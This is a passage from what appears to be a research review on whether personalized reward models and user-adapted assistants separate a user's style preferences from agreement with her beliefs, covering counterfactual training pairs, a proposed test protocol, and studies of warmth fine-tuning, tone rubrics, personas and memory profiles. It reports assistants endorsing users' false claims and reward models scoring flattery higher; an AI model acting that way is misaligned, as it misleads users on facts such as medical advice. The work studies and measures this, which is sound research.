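| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The method clearly worked on vagueness and jargon. For sycophancy, both changes could be noise, so they give little reason to think that the training reduced it. Bharadwaj and colleagues point out that the reward models already chose the sycophantic response less often than people did, so training moved them further from human judgments. That isn't a failure in itself, because the developer is trying to keep people's fondness for agreement out of the reward.

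One likely reason is that the rewriting changed several things at once. The instruction to GPT-4o was to make a response more agreeable, for instance by validating the user's perspective and mirroring their language. In a sample pair about exercise, the sycophantic version compliments the user on an insightful question but takes the same position as the original. A reward model trained on such pairs may learn to score warm responses lower, even though warmth is a style Nora can legitimately prefer.

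The training pairs also gave a weak signal. Suppose a reward model scores the chosen response 2.0 above the rejected one and gives a bonus of 0.5 for agreement. Adding agreement to the rejected response narrows the difference to 1.5. The model still predicts the correct label with probability 0.82, so the error is only 0.18, and the training step is proportionally small. If the developer instead paired the rejected response with its own agreeable version and labelled the plain version the winner, the error would be 0.62. The two responses would differ only in the change GPT-4o had made, so the whole correction would apply to that change.

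### A crossed design for one user

These methods train one reward for everybody. The design below adapts parts of them to Nora's reward, but none of the original studies tested it. It starts with four responses to the same prompt: one short and one long response that agree with her, and one short and one long response that disagree. The label for each pair depends on how the two responses differ and on whether evidence can settle the question.

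| Difference within the pair | Settled question | Contested question |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | Nora's own choice | Nora's own choice |
| Position only | The accurate response wins | Tie |
| Length and position | The accurate response wins | Leave the pair out |

Nora only has to judge the pairs that differ in length. The developer shouldn't show her two false answers just to learn which length she prefers, so on settled questions she compares only accurate answers. Pairs that differ in position don't need her judgment, so the developer can write them once and use them for every user. Language models are a poor substitute for evidence when labelling these pairs. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, three proprietary models acting as judges preferred the sycophantic response roughly 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people.

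For ties, the design uses Crome's loss:

ℓ(d) = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

The loss has slope σ(d) − ½, which is negative when d is below zero and positive when d is above zero, so it is lowest at d = 0. The loss is about 0.69 there and 0.95 at d = 1.5. If two equally long answers take opposite sides on whether eating meat is wrong, training moves their rewards closer together, whichever side the user is on.

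Adding ties to Nora's real choices would dilute her preference for agreement but not remove it. With an agreement weight of 0.90, she picks the agreeing answer in about 71 percent of pairs of equal length. If the developer adds one tie for each of those choices, the best-fitting weight falls to 0.43, and with nine ties per choice it is still 0.08. It is better to replace her choices on such pairs than to add ties alongside them.

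Her brevity weight should likewise be estimated only from pairs that differ in length but take the same position. With a true weight of 1.30, she picks the shorter answer in about 79 percent of these pairs, and the fit recovers 1.30. Her taste for agreement can't inflate the estimate, as it did in the restricted design, because both answers in each pair agree with her equally.

#### Swapping the user's belief

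The developer should also score each pair under opposite beliefs, with the same label both times. This means swapping both the opinion in the prompt and the user's weights.

Identical labels don't guarantee identical treatment. If the correction scores 1.0 above the endorsement for Nora and 3.0 above it for Omar, both users' rewards fit the label, but Nora's is much easier to overturn. The developer can add a term that brings the margins together:

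μ · (m_Nora − m_Omar)²

Here m is the reward of the correction minus the reward of an equally long endorsement, calculated with each user's weights, and μ sets the strength of the term.

Strict invariance can discard useful information. In an example from Veitch and colleagues, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more helpful review, and a predictor that must ignore enthusiasm can't use the extra detail. The margin term still allows an explanatory paragraph about viruses to add more reward for Nora than for Omar, provided that an accurate paragraph earns more than an inaccurate one by the same amount for both.

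### Side effects of rewriting

The crossed design relies on pairs that differ only in position, but language models rarely change just one thing when they rewrite a response. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem in measuring how much an attribute affects a reward model's scores. GPT-4o was told to rewrite responses so that only that attribute changed, but it often fixed typos as well.

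Reber and colleagues rewrote each text twice so that the rewriter's unintended changes would appear on both sides of the comparison. In one example, the attribute was whether a film review started with a vowel, which shouldn't affect the reward. A review full of typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o changed the opening back, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would attribute 2.0 points to the opening letter. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero, because both have clean spelling. Across a dataset, as the researchers added more typos to the reviews that began with a vowel, the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero, while the estimate from single rewriting drifted away from it.

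The proof that the method works assumes that a rewrite's side effects don't depend on its direction, and that they add to the reward independently of the target attribute. Corrected spelling meets the first condition, but a change of position often doesn't, because responses that correct the user tend to be longer than those that agree.

Suppose a reward model gives 0.5 points for agreement and deducts 0.4 for an extra sentence. Suppose also that GPT-4o adds a sentence whenever it turns an endorsement into a correction and removes one whenever it does the reverse. Single and double rewriting would then both estimate the effect of agreement at 0.9 instead of 0.5. The same imbalance in training data would again confound brevity with agreement, which the design was meant to prevent.

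A program can discard pairs whose lengths differ by more than a few words, but hedging and fluency are harder to control. A correction may be more tentative than the endorsement it replaces, and a model may write a falsehood less fluently than the truth. Srivastava and colleagues found rewriting hard to control because changing the style can alter the content and vice versa, so they preferred off-topic ties. But an off-topic pair can't isolate a position, so someone has to check at least a sample of the pairs for differences in stated confidence.

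#### Traces of the rewriting model

A reward model can also learn to recognise who wrote a response. In the training pairs made by Bharadwaj and colleagues, GPT-4o had rewritten only the rejected response, so a model could partly fit the labels by giving GPT-4o's prose lower scores. That shortcut doesn't explain their gains on vagueness and jargon, because the test pairs were made with double rewriting, in which GPT-4o rewrote both responses. It could still affect scores elsewhere, although average RewardBench scores barely changed.

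Fein and colleagues found that reward models respond to the writing of particular language models, so the same model should write all four responses in the crossed design. If people wrote the corrections and a model wrote the endorsements, the reward model could learn to prefer human prose, which would look like a preference for the truth.

#### Agreement that the pairs don't cover

Veitch and colleagues caution that models may not generalize well from counterfactual examples, even where such examples are available. A reward model trained on written pairs about antibiotics and vaccines might stop rewarding myths about those subjects but still reward myths about others.

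Crome offers some evidence of wider transfer. Its pairwise model, built on Gemma-2-9B, beat the comparison models on 21 of 23 kinds of altered text, none of which its training had targeted. But the alterations were changes such as paraphrases, stray punctuation and irrelevant code. Recognising an unfamiliar way of agreeing with someone is harder, so a developer should keep whole subjects out of the training pairs and test the model on them.

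None of the four responses is evasive, so the labels don't lower the score of an evasive reply like "Ask your doctor what's suitable", and Nora's brevity weight raises that score because the reply is short. On settled questions, the developer can add a fifth, evasive response and label it worse than both the short and the long correction.

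## What tests of personalized reward models have shown

To directly test whether a reward model separates style from agreement, researchers could fit it to one user and have it score pairs of answers that match in style and differ only in whether they agree with her beliefs. No published experiment seems to have done this. Researchers have instead tested how well personalized reward models predict users' choices, whether formatting explains those predictions, and whether better predictions lead to better answers. These tests can show that a model has learned something about a user, but not that it has learned only her style preferences, because a model that rewards agreement will also predict her choices well if she tends to choose answers that agree with her.

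### Planted tastes

With simulated users, researchers can easily check what a model has learned because they decide what each user likes. Barreto and colleagues used the thirteen countable properties described earlier to measure how accuracy on a new user's choices grew with the number of pairs that user had ranked.

| Pairs ranked | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
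| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which received ten of the user's rankings in their prompts, did no better than chance.

The simulated users had no opinions, cared equally about every property, and always chose the response that scored higher. Real people are less consistent, so a model would probably learn less from ten of their choices. Researchers could use the same set-up for a simple first version of the direct test by giving each simulated user a view on some question and adding agreement with that view as a fourteenth property. They could then check which remedies recover the user's preferences on the other thirteen properties without rewarding agreement.

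In a second experiment, Barreto and colleagues used public reward models as stand-ins for users. They kept only the response pairs on which at least three of these models disagreed with the majority. They trained the reward-feature model on the preferences of all but one stand-in, then adapted it to the remaining one using 50 pairs. In most cases, it matched or beat both a non-personalized reward model and a version of that model with its last layer refitted to the stand-in. Some stand-ins may have rewarded agreement with the user's beliefs, since Shapira and colleagues found that public reward models often score a response that repeats a user's mistake above one that corrects it. But the experiment measured only how well the model predicted each stand-in's choices, so reproducing this preference would have counted as predicting correctly.

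Eldagla and colleagues built a stricter test with 60 artificial users, each of whom liked a few of ten concepts and disliked a few others. A language model wrote 20 responses to each of 60 prompts, and every user judged the same responses. This mattered because a single shared reward could have succeeded by detecting whom a response was written for if each user had seen only responses written for them. At least two users made opposite choices on 37 percent of the response pairs.

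The researchers then predicted each user's held-out choices twice, once with that user's own fitted reward and once with another user's. The user's own reward was about 40 percentage points more accurate. This comparison is useful for the direct test because it measures how much of a model's accuracy comes from fitting the individual user. Even so, the method matched only about half of the fitted rewards to the right user.

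### Real users

On PRISM and Community Alignment, the same comparison gave a difference of about zero, so a stranger's fitted reward predicted a real user's choices as well as the user's own did. To check whether they had penalized personal differences too heavily, Eldagla and colleagues tried nine penalty strengths, including no penalty, and the personal terms never helped. New users did not benefit either, whether the model had 5, 10, 25 or 50 of their pairs.

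The method did find the artificial preference that the researchers added to the PRISM data. They split the users into two groups, removed any existing preference along one direction in the reward model's internal features, and gave the groups opposite preferences along it. With 15 pairs per user, personal rewards correctly predicted 88 percent of choices, compared with 57 percent for a shared reward.

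The planted preference was probably easier to find than a real one. Eldagla and colleagues represented all the responses with one frozen reward model and defined the planted preferences as directions in that representation, so the representation was bound to contain them. It may not contain real preferences, and the researchers limit their null result to what this method can recover from this data and representation. Barreto and colleagues found that features from a reward model trained without rater labels were a poor basis for personalization, which could explain part of the null result.

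Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, also found no benefit from personalization on PRISM. Their shared reward model predicted 77.9 percent of choices, while the personalized ones predicted between 52.8 and 74.3 percent. Eldagla and colleagues trained different models on different splits, so the two studies' accuracies aren't comparable.

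These results are only partly reassuring about sycophancy. Personal terms that add nothing can't do much to reward responses for agreeing with Nora's beliefs, but the shared part of the reward may still favour agreement.

Eldagla and colleagues provide a little evidence about that shared part. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write contrasting responses for eleven concepts, including sycophancy, and computed a direction for each concept. The original reward model's scoring direction pointed away from the sycophancy direction, with a cosine of −0.40. The shared direction fitted to Community Alignment users had a cosine of −0.03 with the sycophancy direction, no larger in magnitude than a random direction might have.

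This does not prove that the fitted reward ignores sycophancy. Two directions can be nearly at right angles and still rank responses similarly. On the same dataset, the shared direction and the original scoring direction had a cosine of only 0.05, but their scores had a correlation of 0.75. The concept directions also depend on which model wrote the examples. For repetition, a second model's examples produced a direction that pointed the opposite way. Scoring matched pairs would avoid both problems.

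### Formatting that passes for preference

A bug in the released code for LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues, let a model predict choices almost perfectly without learning anyone's taste. Eldagla and colleagues found that the code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a Python list, so the rejected responses reached the reward model inside brackets and quotation marks. All the learned features converged on the direction that marked this formatting. The held-out data had the same flaw, so the model appeared to predict about 98 percent of new choices. When the researchers formatted both responses the same way, accuracy fell to about 59 percent, no better than the reward model LoRe had started from.

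Rezk and colleagues report that LoRe's released code does not reproduce its claimed advantage over a shared reward model. The method may still work on simpler data. On a set of summaries where users differed in only one stylistic preference, Rezk and colleagues' own version of LoRe predicted 82.6 percent of choices, compared with 73.7 percent for the shared model.

Testing on held-out pairs could not expose the bug, but testing each user's weights on another user's choices would have. The brackets marked the losing response for every user, so Omar's weights would have predicted Nora's choices as well as her own weights did. An accidental link between brevity and agreement would be harder to catch because it can differ between users.

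Rezk and colleagues had a similar problem when they built a benchmark from researchers' abstracts and their titles. At first, a language model wrote the rejected titles, and simple classifiers could pick out the machine-written text without any information about the author's taste. The team replaced those titles with ones that other people had written for similar abstracts.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested for such shortcuts more systematically. Each of its 2,830 questions comes with a list of what the user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that covered these points and a second, the "rejected" response, that avoided them. On a five-point scale, human raters gave the rejected responses about 1.5 for meeting the user's needs but 4.3 to 4.7 for factuality, relevance and helpfulness. The two responses therefore differ mainly in how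 well they fit the user, although the rejected ones are also slightly worse in general quality.

Ma and colleagues tested whether style alone could identify the chosen responses by training two classifiers that ignored content. One used only the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of". The other used length, sentence length, punctuation and similar counts. Both were 61 to 65 percent accurate across the benchmark's three subject areas, where chance is 50 percent. An ordinary reward model they fine-tuned scored only 58 to 61 percent, although the comparison favours the classifiers because they trained on part of the benchmark. These results show that style helps predict which response was chosen, so Ma and colleagues are too generous in concluding that it is not a reliable shortcut.

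The paraphrase test is more convincing. A language model reworded every response while keeping its meaning, and the accuracy of six public reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points. Oddly, the accuracies before rewording don't match the paper's main results. The largest Skywork model starts at 62.0 percent in the paraphrase test but averages 68.5 percent in the main results, and that 6.5-point gap is larger than any change the test found.

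Even taken at face value, the paraphrase test only changes the style and keeps the content. A direct test for Nora's case must also change the position and keep the style. Ma and colleagues' benchmark isn't suited to this second comparison because its users differ in what they want covered, not in what they believe. Its main results also leave out the user's profile, so they measure how far personal wishes overlap with general quality.

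### From ranking answers to producing them

A reward model's high accuracy on pairs of answers matters only if it leads to answers that suit the user. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), three annotators compared generic answers with answers personalized using attributes inferred from real people's chat logs. They judged 54.6 percent of the personalized answers no better than the generic ones. Small reward models trained on these ratings reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with human judgments.

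The annotators did not agree much with one another either, with a correlation of 0.325. A model could still do better than 0.3, because by the standard formula for averaging raters, one that captured their shared opinion perfectly would have a correlation of about 0.77 with the average of three such annotators.

The annotators were also judging for people they didn't know. Zhang and colleagues write that the user should ideally be the judge. That is right for tone and length, but it would bring back the problem of self-agreement, because Nora would then rate answers about her own beliefs.

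Rezk and colleagues studied what policies write under a personalized reward, using reward-guided decoding, in which the reward model influences each word as the policy writes it. They also measured whether the combined score of policy and reward ranked the user's preferred response first. On the summaries, a reward model's own accuracy correlated only weakly with how well the combined score did this (Kendall rank correlation of 0.08 to 0.31).

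Reward-model accuracy was even less closely linked to how well the generated text matched the author's own. On the title benchmark, Rezk and colleagues counted how many words each generated title shared with the author's real one. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, reward models whose accuracy differed by 20 percentage points led to nearly identical scores, 45.9 to 46.0. The policy scored 48.9 when it was simply shown some of the author's earlier abstracts and titles. When each reward model was used to score the text it had guided, one rated that text above unguided text almost 100 percent of the time, although the guided titles matched the real ones slightly less well.

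Counting shared words is a crude way to measure taste, and titles are an unusual kind of writing. Guided decoding also requires the reward model to score unfinished text, which most reward models never see in training. Best-of-n selection scores only complete responses, so its results may track the reward model's ranking accuracy more closely.

Ma and colleagues tested best-of-n with 16 candidates from a small policy. Across six reward models, the rank correlation between accuracy on their benchmark and the quality of the selected answers was only 0.26, and it was 0.37 when they trained the policy with reinforcement learning. With six models, correlations of that size could easily be chance, and the reward model with the lowest accuracy produced the second-best answers both times. These results are weak support for their description of the benchmark as a faithful predictor of how a reward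 model will steer a policy. A reward model that passes a test of agreement on prepared pairs could therefore still select flattering answers from a real policy.

### What politically sorted feedback taught

Törnberg and colleagues trained policies on simulated feedback drawn from Pew survey data on how Democrats and Republicans answer the same questions. Their experiment shows what can happen when feedback comes mostly from people who share a political outlook. Because they didn't train reward models, it can't show whether a personalized reward separates style from agreement.

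The models generalized beyond the answers in their training data. In all 15 runs, five for each of three model families, the copy trained on mostly Democratic feedback gave more Democratic-leaning answers to new questions, on average, than the other copy did. The copies of GPT-OSS-20B, the third family, differed on 21 percent of questions, a rate between those of the two families described earlier.

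The size of the shift depended on how the researchers trained the models. With gentler training, the two copies of Qwen and of Mistral differed on only 3 to 4 percent of questions. In a smaller model, having 50 simulated users judge each question instead of 10 raised the difference from 21 to 33 percent, although the audience's views stayed the same. Replacing each copy's feedback with feedback from the whole population cut the difference from 32 to 4 percent. The researchers ran each of these smaller experiments only once.

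Two copies trained on the same feedback would also differ slightly by chance. The main experiment had no such pair for comparison, so the consistent political direction of the differences is better evidence than the percentages. A personalized reward model is fitted to one user's feedback instead of feedback pooled from many people, so its audience is that one user. But most of the survey questions concern opinions, so the experiment doesn't show that feedback would make a model misstate facts to please its audience.

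### A protocol for the direct test

The test needs several hundred settled questions on subjects absent from the reward model's training. For each question, one writer should produce the four answers of the crossed design (a short and a long endorsement, and a short and a long correction) as well as an evasive reply. The researchers also need users whose beliefs they have recorded separately, including people who share a taste in style but disagree about the facts. After fitting each user's weights to ordinary choices, they would take four steps:

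1. Flip the belief. Keep Nora's weights and change the opinion in her prompt from "antibiotics cure colds" to "antibiotics don't cure colds".
2. Swap the weights. Keep the prompt and replace Nora's weights with Omar's.
3. Cross style with position. Repeat the first two steps with short answers and with long ones, then compare short endorsements with long corrections.
4. Repeat under best-of-n. Have a policy write up to 40 responses to each prompt, select one with each user's reward, and count endorsements, corrections and evasions.

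The main measurement is the margin, which is the reward for a correction minus the reward for an equally long endorsement. The table below uses the weights from an earlier example. Nora and Omar both weight agreement with the prompt at 0.5, but Nora weights endorsing the myth at 0.4 and Omar weights it at −0.4.

| Weights | Prompt states the myth | Prompt states the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Nora's | −1.3 | −0.3 |
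| Omar's | +0.3 | +1.3 |

Flipping the belief changes the margin by 1.0 because of the agreement feature, and swapping the weights changes it by 1.6 because the model puts personal weights on a position. A model that separated taste from belief and favoured accuracy would have the same positive margin in all four cells.

Some of the change after a swap may come from differences in reward scale, since Poddar and colleagues found that learned rewards can be much larger for one user than for another. Researchers can estimate this part by repeating the swap on questions on which both users agree, then subtract it from the original change.

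No real model will give exactly equal margins, so researchers should set a tolerance in advance, based on β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If 5 percent of the policy's answers endorse a myth, an unwanted reward bonus of 0.1 for endorsing it raises that share to 5.5 percent when β = 1 and to 12.5 percent when β = 0.1.

The whole confidence interval for the change in margin should fall within the tolerance, because a small study can easily miss a real effect. If the change has a standard deviation of 0.5 across questions, 100 questions give a 95 percent interval of about ±0.1, and 400 questions give about ±0.05. Researchers should also test the protocol on simulated users with a planted preference for agreement, to confirm that it detects that preference.

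Results from tests that vary both style and position need careful interpretation. Suppose a correction scores 1.0 above an equally long endorsement for everyone, and Nora's brevity weight adds 1.30 to short responses. A short endorsement then beats a long correction by 0.3. The same would happen for any user who likes brevity as much as she does, whatever they believe, so this isn't a failure to separate style from agreement. Choosing the short endorsement would still give Nora bad medical advice, so the developer should cap the brevity weight.

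Best-of-n selection can reveal a bias that looks minor on prepared pairs. Suppose that 5 percent of a policy's responses endorse the myth, and that the reward model adds 0.5 to the scores of those responses. If scores otherwise follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 40 responses will endorse the myth about 12 percent of the time. The policy's own responses may also flatter Nora in ways that the prepared answers don't.

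A result would count as separation if it met three conditions. First, on pairs that differ only in style, Nora's own weights should predict her choices better than other people's weights do. Second, on settled questions, the margin should stay positive, and neither flipping the belief nor swapping the weights should move it by more than the tolerance. Third, under best-of-n, the share of endorsements should not rise above the policy's starting rate, it should be the same for users who share Nora's taste in style but not her beliefs, and evasive replies should not become more common. The first condition is needed because a reward model that had learned nothing about Nora could meet the other two.

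## Whether adapting tone and using profiles makes assistants agree more

The experiments below tested finished assistants, not reward models. In each one, researchers changed an assistant's tone or told it something about the user, then checked whether its answers became less accurate or more agreeable. The results bear on personalized rewards only indirectly, because a policy trained on such a reward might not change in the same way. But they do test whether an assistant can change its manner and keep its substance, which anyone who builds a personalized reward assumes it can.

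### Training an assistant to be warm

The most thorough test of tone comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 3,667 responses from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite each one in a warmer style while preserving the exact meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewrites, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o itself, and compared each with its original version on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

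On average, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often than the original models. The increase was largest on medical questions (8.6 points) and smallest on trivia (4.9 points). The range in the paper's abstract, 10 to 30 points, is higher than these averages and presumably describes the worst-affected models or conditions. When the user mentioned feeling sad, the average gap widened to 11.9 points.

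Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Four of the five warm models did about as well as their originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the training had not simply damaged them. The warm models wrote shorter answers (an average of 734 characters, compared with 877 for the originals), but the gap was still 6.99 points after adjusting for length.

In the most informative control, the researchers rewrote the same conversations in a cold style, which was direct, concise and emotionally neutral, and trained three of the models on them with the same method. The cold models' error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13, so something about the warm rewrites causes the loss of accuracy, rather than fine-tuning on rewritten text by itself.

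To measure sycophancy, the researchers added a false belief to each question, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. The warm models then had an error rate 11 points higher than the originals, and 12.1 points higher if the user also expressed an emotion. Without either addition, the gap in this analysis was 6.8 points.

Most of the 11 points is therefore not specific to agreement, since the warm models were already less accurate when the user had stated no belief. The remaining 4 points are hard to interpret because a constant effect of warmth on the odds of an error could produce most of them, even if warmth created no special tendency to give in to users. The study's main regression implies that warmth multiplies those odds by about 1.53. If an original model is wrong 15 percent of the time, this adds about 6 points. If a false belief raises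 that error rate to 35 percent, the same multiplier adds about 10.

Testing models with users who state correct beliefs would help show whether the models have become more agreeable or generally less reliable. Only a more agreeable model should do better when the user is right. Either way, a warmer assistant would be more likely to confirm to Nora that antibiotics cure colds, and it might also make more mistakes when she asks a neutral question.

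### How a rubric for tone can reward deference

In reinforcement learning, the risk depends on how the developer defines the tone. Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied this with rubrics, written instructions that tell a language model how to grade responses. They searched about 3,600 values that AI assistants express in real conversations for the ones most likely to encourage flattery. In one step, they gave a language model 20 scenarios, each with a sycophantic response and an appropriate one, and asked which response a judge who strongly valued courtesy would prefer. It chose the sycophantic response in 18 of the 20 scenarios, and the result was the same for empathy.

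They selected 20 such values and had Claude Opus write a rubric for each. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but many of the rubrics rewarded it without using the word. According to the courtesy rubric, a great response "never contradicts or embarrasses the user". The supportiveness rubric penalises responses that challenge the user's position, and under the social harmony rubric, the grader should favour avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

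Politeness doesn't require agreement. A doctor can politely tell a patient that antibiotics won't help. But polite people seldom contradict others, so a description of polite behaviour easily turns into a rule against contradiction. A grader that follows this rule scores a polite correction lower than a polite endorsement.

The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, some with these rubrics and others with opposite rubrics that discouraged each value. After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to express the values agreed inappropriately in 39.88 percent of test cases, compared with 36.93 percent for the copies trained against them and 37.89 percent for a copy trained with a neutral rubric. For all 20 values, training to express the value led to more inappropriate agreement than training against it. The difference was largest for supportiveness, at almost 6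 percentage points. The average difference grew from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 2.95 after 1,000.

The effect is consistent but small, at 2 points above the neutral rubric. The researchers had also chosen values that were likely to produce it. When they tried 20 values picked at random, some raised agreement and others lowered it. The experiment used one small model and one training method. It is good evidence that training with a badly worded rubric can make a model more deferential, but it doesn't show how often this happens with real rubrics.

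A style head for warmth would have the same problem if its labels came from a rubric that counted validating the user's views as warmth. But a developer can find that criterion in the rubric and delete it before training, whereas a preference for agreement in ordinary ratings is much harder to spot.

### Agreeable characters

Many developers set an assistant's manner by describing a character instead of training the model further. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) tested 275 such descriptions, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, on 13 small open models. Each model first filled in a personality questionnaire about every character to measure the character's agreeableness. It then played the character and responded to 4,950 opinions, each followed by a request for agreement such as "Don't you agree?"

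In 9 of the 13 models, more agreeable characters agreed with users more often. The correlation reached 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model, it was −0.48, so more agreeable characters agreed less often.

This result is partly true by construction. The questionnaire counts a preference for avoiding conflict as agreeableness, so a model that faithfully plays an agreeable character will avoid contradicting people. The prompts also asked for opinions on ethics, politics and personal choices, where agreeing is often not a mistake. The researchers scored responses by matching keywords, which could miss agreement that a character expresses in an unusual way.

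Playing a character can raise agreement but, more surprisingly, often lowered it. Each of the nine models with a positive correlation agreed less often, on average across characters, than it did with no character. Llama 3.1 8B agreed about 36 percent of the time as a plain assistant and about 5 percent of the time on average in character. Shah and colleagues suggest that an explicit character gives the model a set role to follow.

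### What a user profile adds

Assistants with memory features often place a description of the user before the question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the effect on 14 models with 3,298 test messages, each written for one of 953 invented people and containing a claim of known validity. They compared each model's responses with and without various kinds of context, some of which included a conversation of about 32,000 tokens.

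| Context placed before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Profile of the person the message was written for | +6.97 |
| The same profile, then a conversation with that person | +3.53 |
| The same profile, then an unrelated science and coding conversation | +2.42 |
| Conversation with the same or another person, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Profile of a different person | Little change |
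| Unrelated science and coding conversation | −1.45 |

In the controls, neither extra text alone nor a profile of somebody else raised agreement. The matched profile raised it in all 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini.

The small increases need careful interpretation because some of the Claude models rarely agreed inappropriately to begin with. A rise from 0.2 to 0.5 percent, for example, would be only 0.3 points but would more than double the rate. Still, developers want an assistant that hardly ever endorses a false claim, with or without a profile, and the result shows that a model can have access to a profile and remain reliable on these messages.

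The researchers caution that the effects they measured are probably larger than those in ordinary use. Language models wrote the messages to suit the invented people, whose preferences were clearer and more uniform than those of real users. A matched profile therefore often provides background that makes the claim seem more natural. The experiment can't distinguish flattery from agreement that occurs because the claim seems more plausible in context.

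*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real people instead. For two weeks, 38 students in the United States sent a chatbot their everyday questions, an average of 90 each. The researchers then had five models give personal advice, with and without this history, and checked how often the advice failed to point out that the person asking had done something wrong. They also tried replacing the full history with a memory profile, a short summary of what the history revealed about the user.

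With memory profiles, this kind of agreement increased by 45 percent in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent in GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change with a profile but a 25 percent increase with the full conversations. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either. Agreement also increased after synthetic conversations unrelated to the user, by 15 percent in Llama 4 Scout and 9 percent in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of the increase in those two models may therefore come simply from having a long conversation, whereas Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a small decrease.

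Jain and colleagues also asked participants to rate how closely explanations of political topics reflected their own views. Assistants shifted their explanations towards the user's views without being told to, but only when they could infer those views from the conversations. In those cases, the rating rose by about 0.25 to 0.5 on a four-point scale. GPT 4.1 Mini inferred the politics of 71 percent of participants at least somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45 percent.

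Neither experiment focused on plain factual errors. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) included 100 questions that contained a false fact related to the user's profile, and scored how well assistants resisted it, from 0 (gives in completely) to 100 (resists completely). GPT-4o-mini scored 81 without memory and between 37.8 and 44.4 with four different memory systems. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 92.4 to between 52.1 and 59.8. Both models also resisted one-sided moral claims less with every memory system.

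Hu and colleagues found that the models' attention per token was at least twice as high for retrieved memories as for the question. This suggests that the memories reduce the question's influence on the answer, although attention weights are weak evidence about why a model gives a particular answer. Filtering or compressing the memories helped only partly and often made the assistants worse at legitimate personalization.

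Reward models that read a plain-language summary of the user, such as the system by Nam and colleagues described earlier, are the closest to these assistants. If a summary can make an assistant more willing to endorse a false claim, it might also make a reward model score that endorsement higher. Nobody seems to have tested this, but the matched and mismatched profiles could be used directly to test it. A developer could let the summary set only the weights on named style heads and withhold it from the head that judges quality. For assistants, Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly suggest leaving out the profile when a question calls for factual correction.

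### What users say and who they are

A profile can influence an answer by stating the user's opinion or by revealing what kind of person the user is. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) varied the two independently. They wrote 450 policy dilemmas, each with a neutral news item. They then had 13 models comment on each item under four conditions: no information about the user, a political identity such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives", a first-person opinion, and both. Three language models rated each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

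The table shows how much the answers given to right-leaning and left-leaning users differed for three of the models. A negative number means that the model's answers shifted away from the user's political views.

| Model | Pull of an identity label | Pull of a stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Across the 13 models, the two effects had a rank correlation of −0.76, so models that responded strongly to one tended to respond weakly to the other. A test that only added opinions to the prompt would have rated Kimi-K2.5 as independent of its users, although it was among the models that adapted most to their identity. When a user labelled as a committed conservative expressed a left-leaning view, Kimi-K2.5 still moved 6.9 points to the right, in line with a stereotype of the user rather than the view the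 user had expressed.

This resembles the distinction in a reward model between an agreement feature and a personal weight on a position, and it is a practical reason to test for the two separately.

When the prompt contained both an identity and an opinion, the combined shift was smaller than the sum of the separate shifts and close to the larger of the two. Adding an opinion to a detailed profile may therefore change an answer only slightly, because the profile has already caused most of the shift.

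The raters judged that 9 percent of comments written without information about the user left out one side's facts, compared with 20 percent of those written with the user's identity and 28 percent of those written with the user's opinion. Comments shaped by identity alone therefore looked more balanced than those shaped by an opinion, even when their position had moved, which makes the bias harder for the user to notice.

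These policy questions have no settled answer, so a change of position isn't in itself an error. Fu and colleagues also prompted the model for an opinion on behalf of a user with the given background, which invites tailoring. They checked for only two models that the effects didn't depend on where in the prompt the information appeared. The ratings are also less reliable when both kinds of information are present. On a sample of those comments, the models' ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.63.

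### Where tone changed and judgment did not

Kelley and Riedl provide the best evidence that an assistant can adapt its manner without agreeing more. They gave nine models a description of an invented user, including demographic details and personality traits, and had a language model compare the resulting answers with answers written without the description. The table shows how often, on average, the personalized answer had more of each quality. A figure of 50 percent means the description made no difference.

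| Quality of the answer | Requests for personal advice | Judgments of users who had behaved badly |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's emotions | 65.8% | 63.8% |
| Hedges or defers | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 26.8% | 50.9% |

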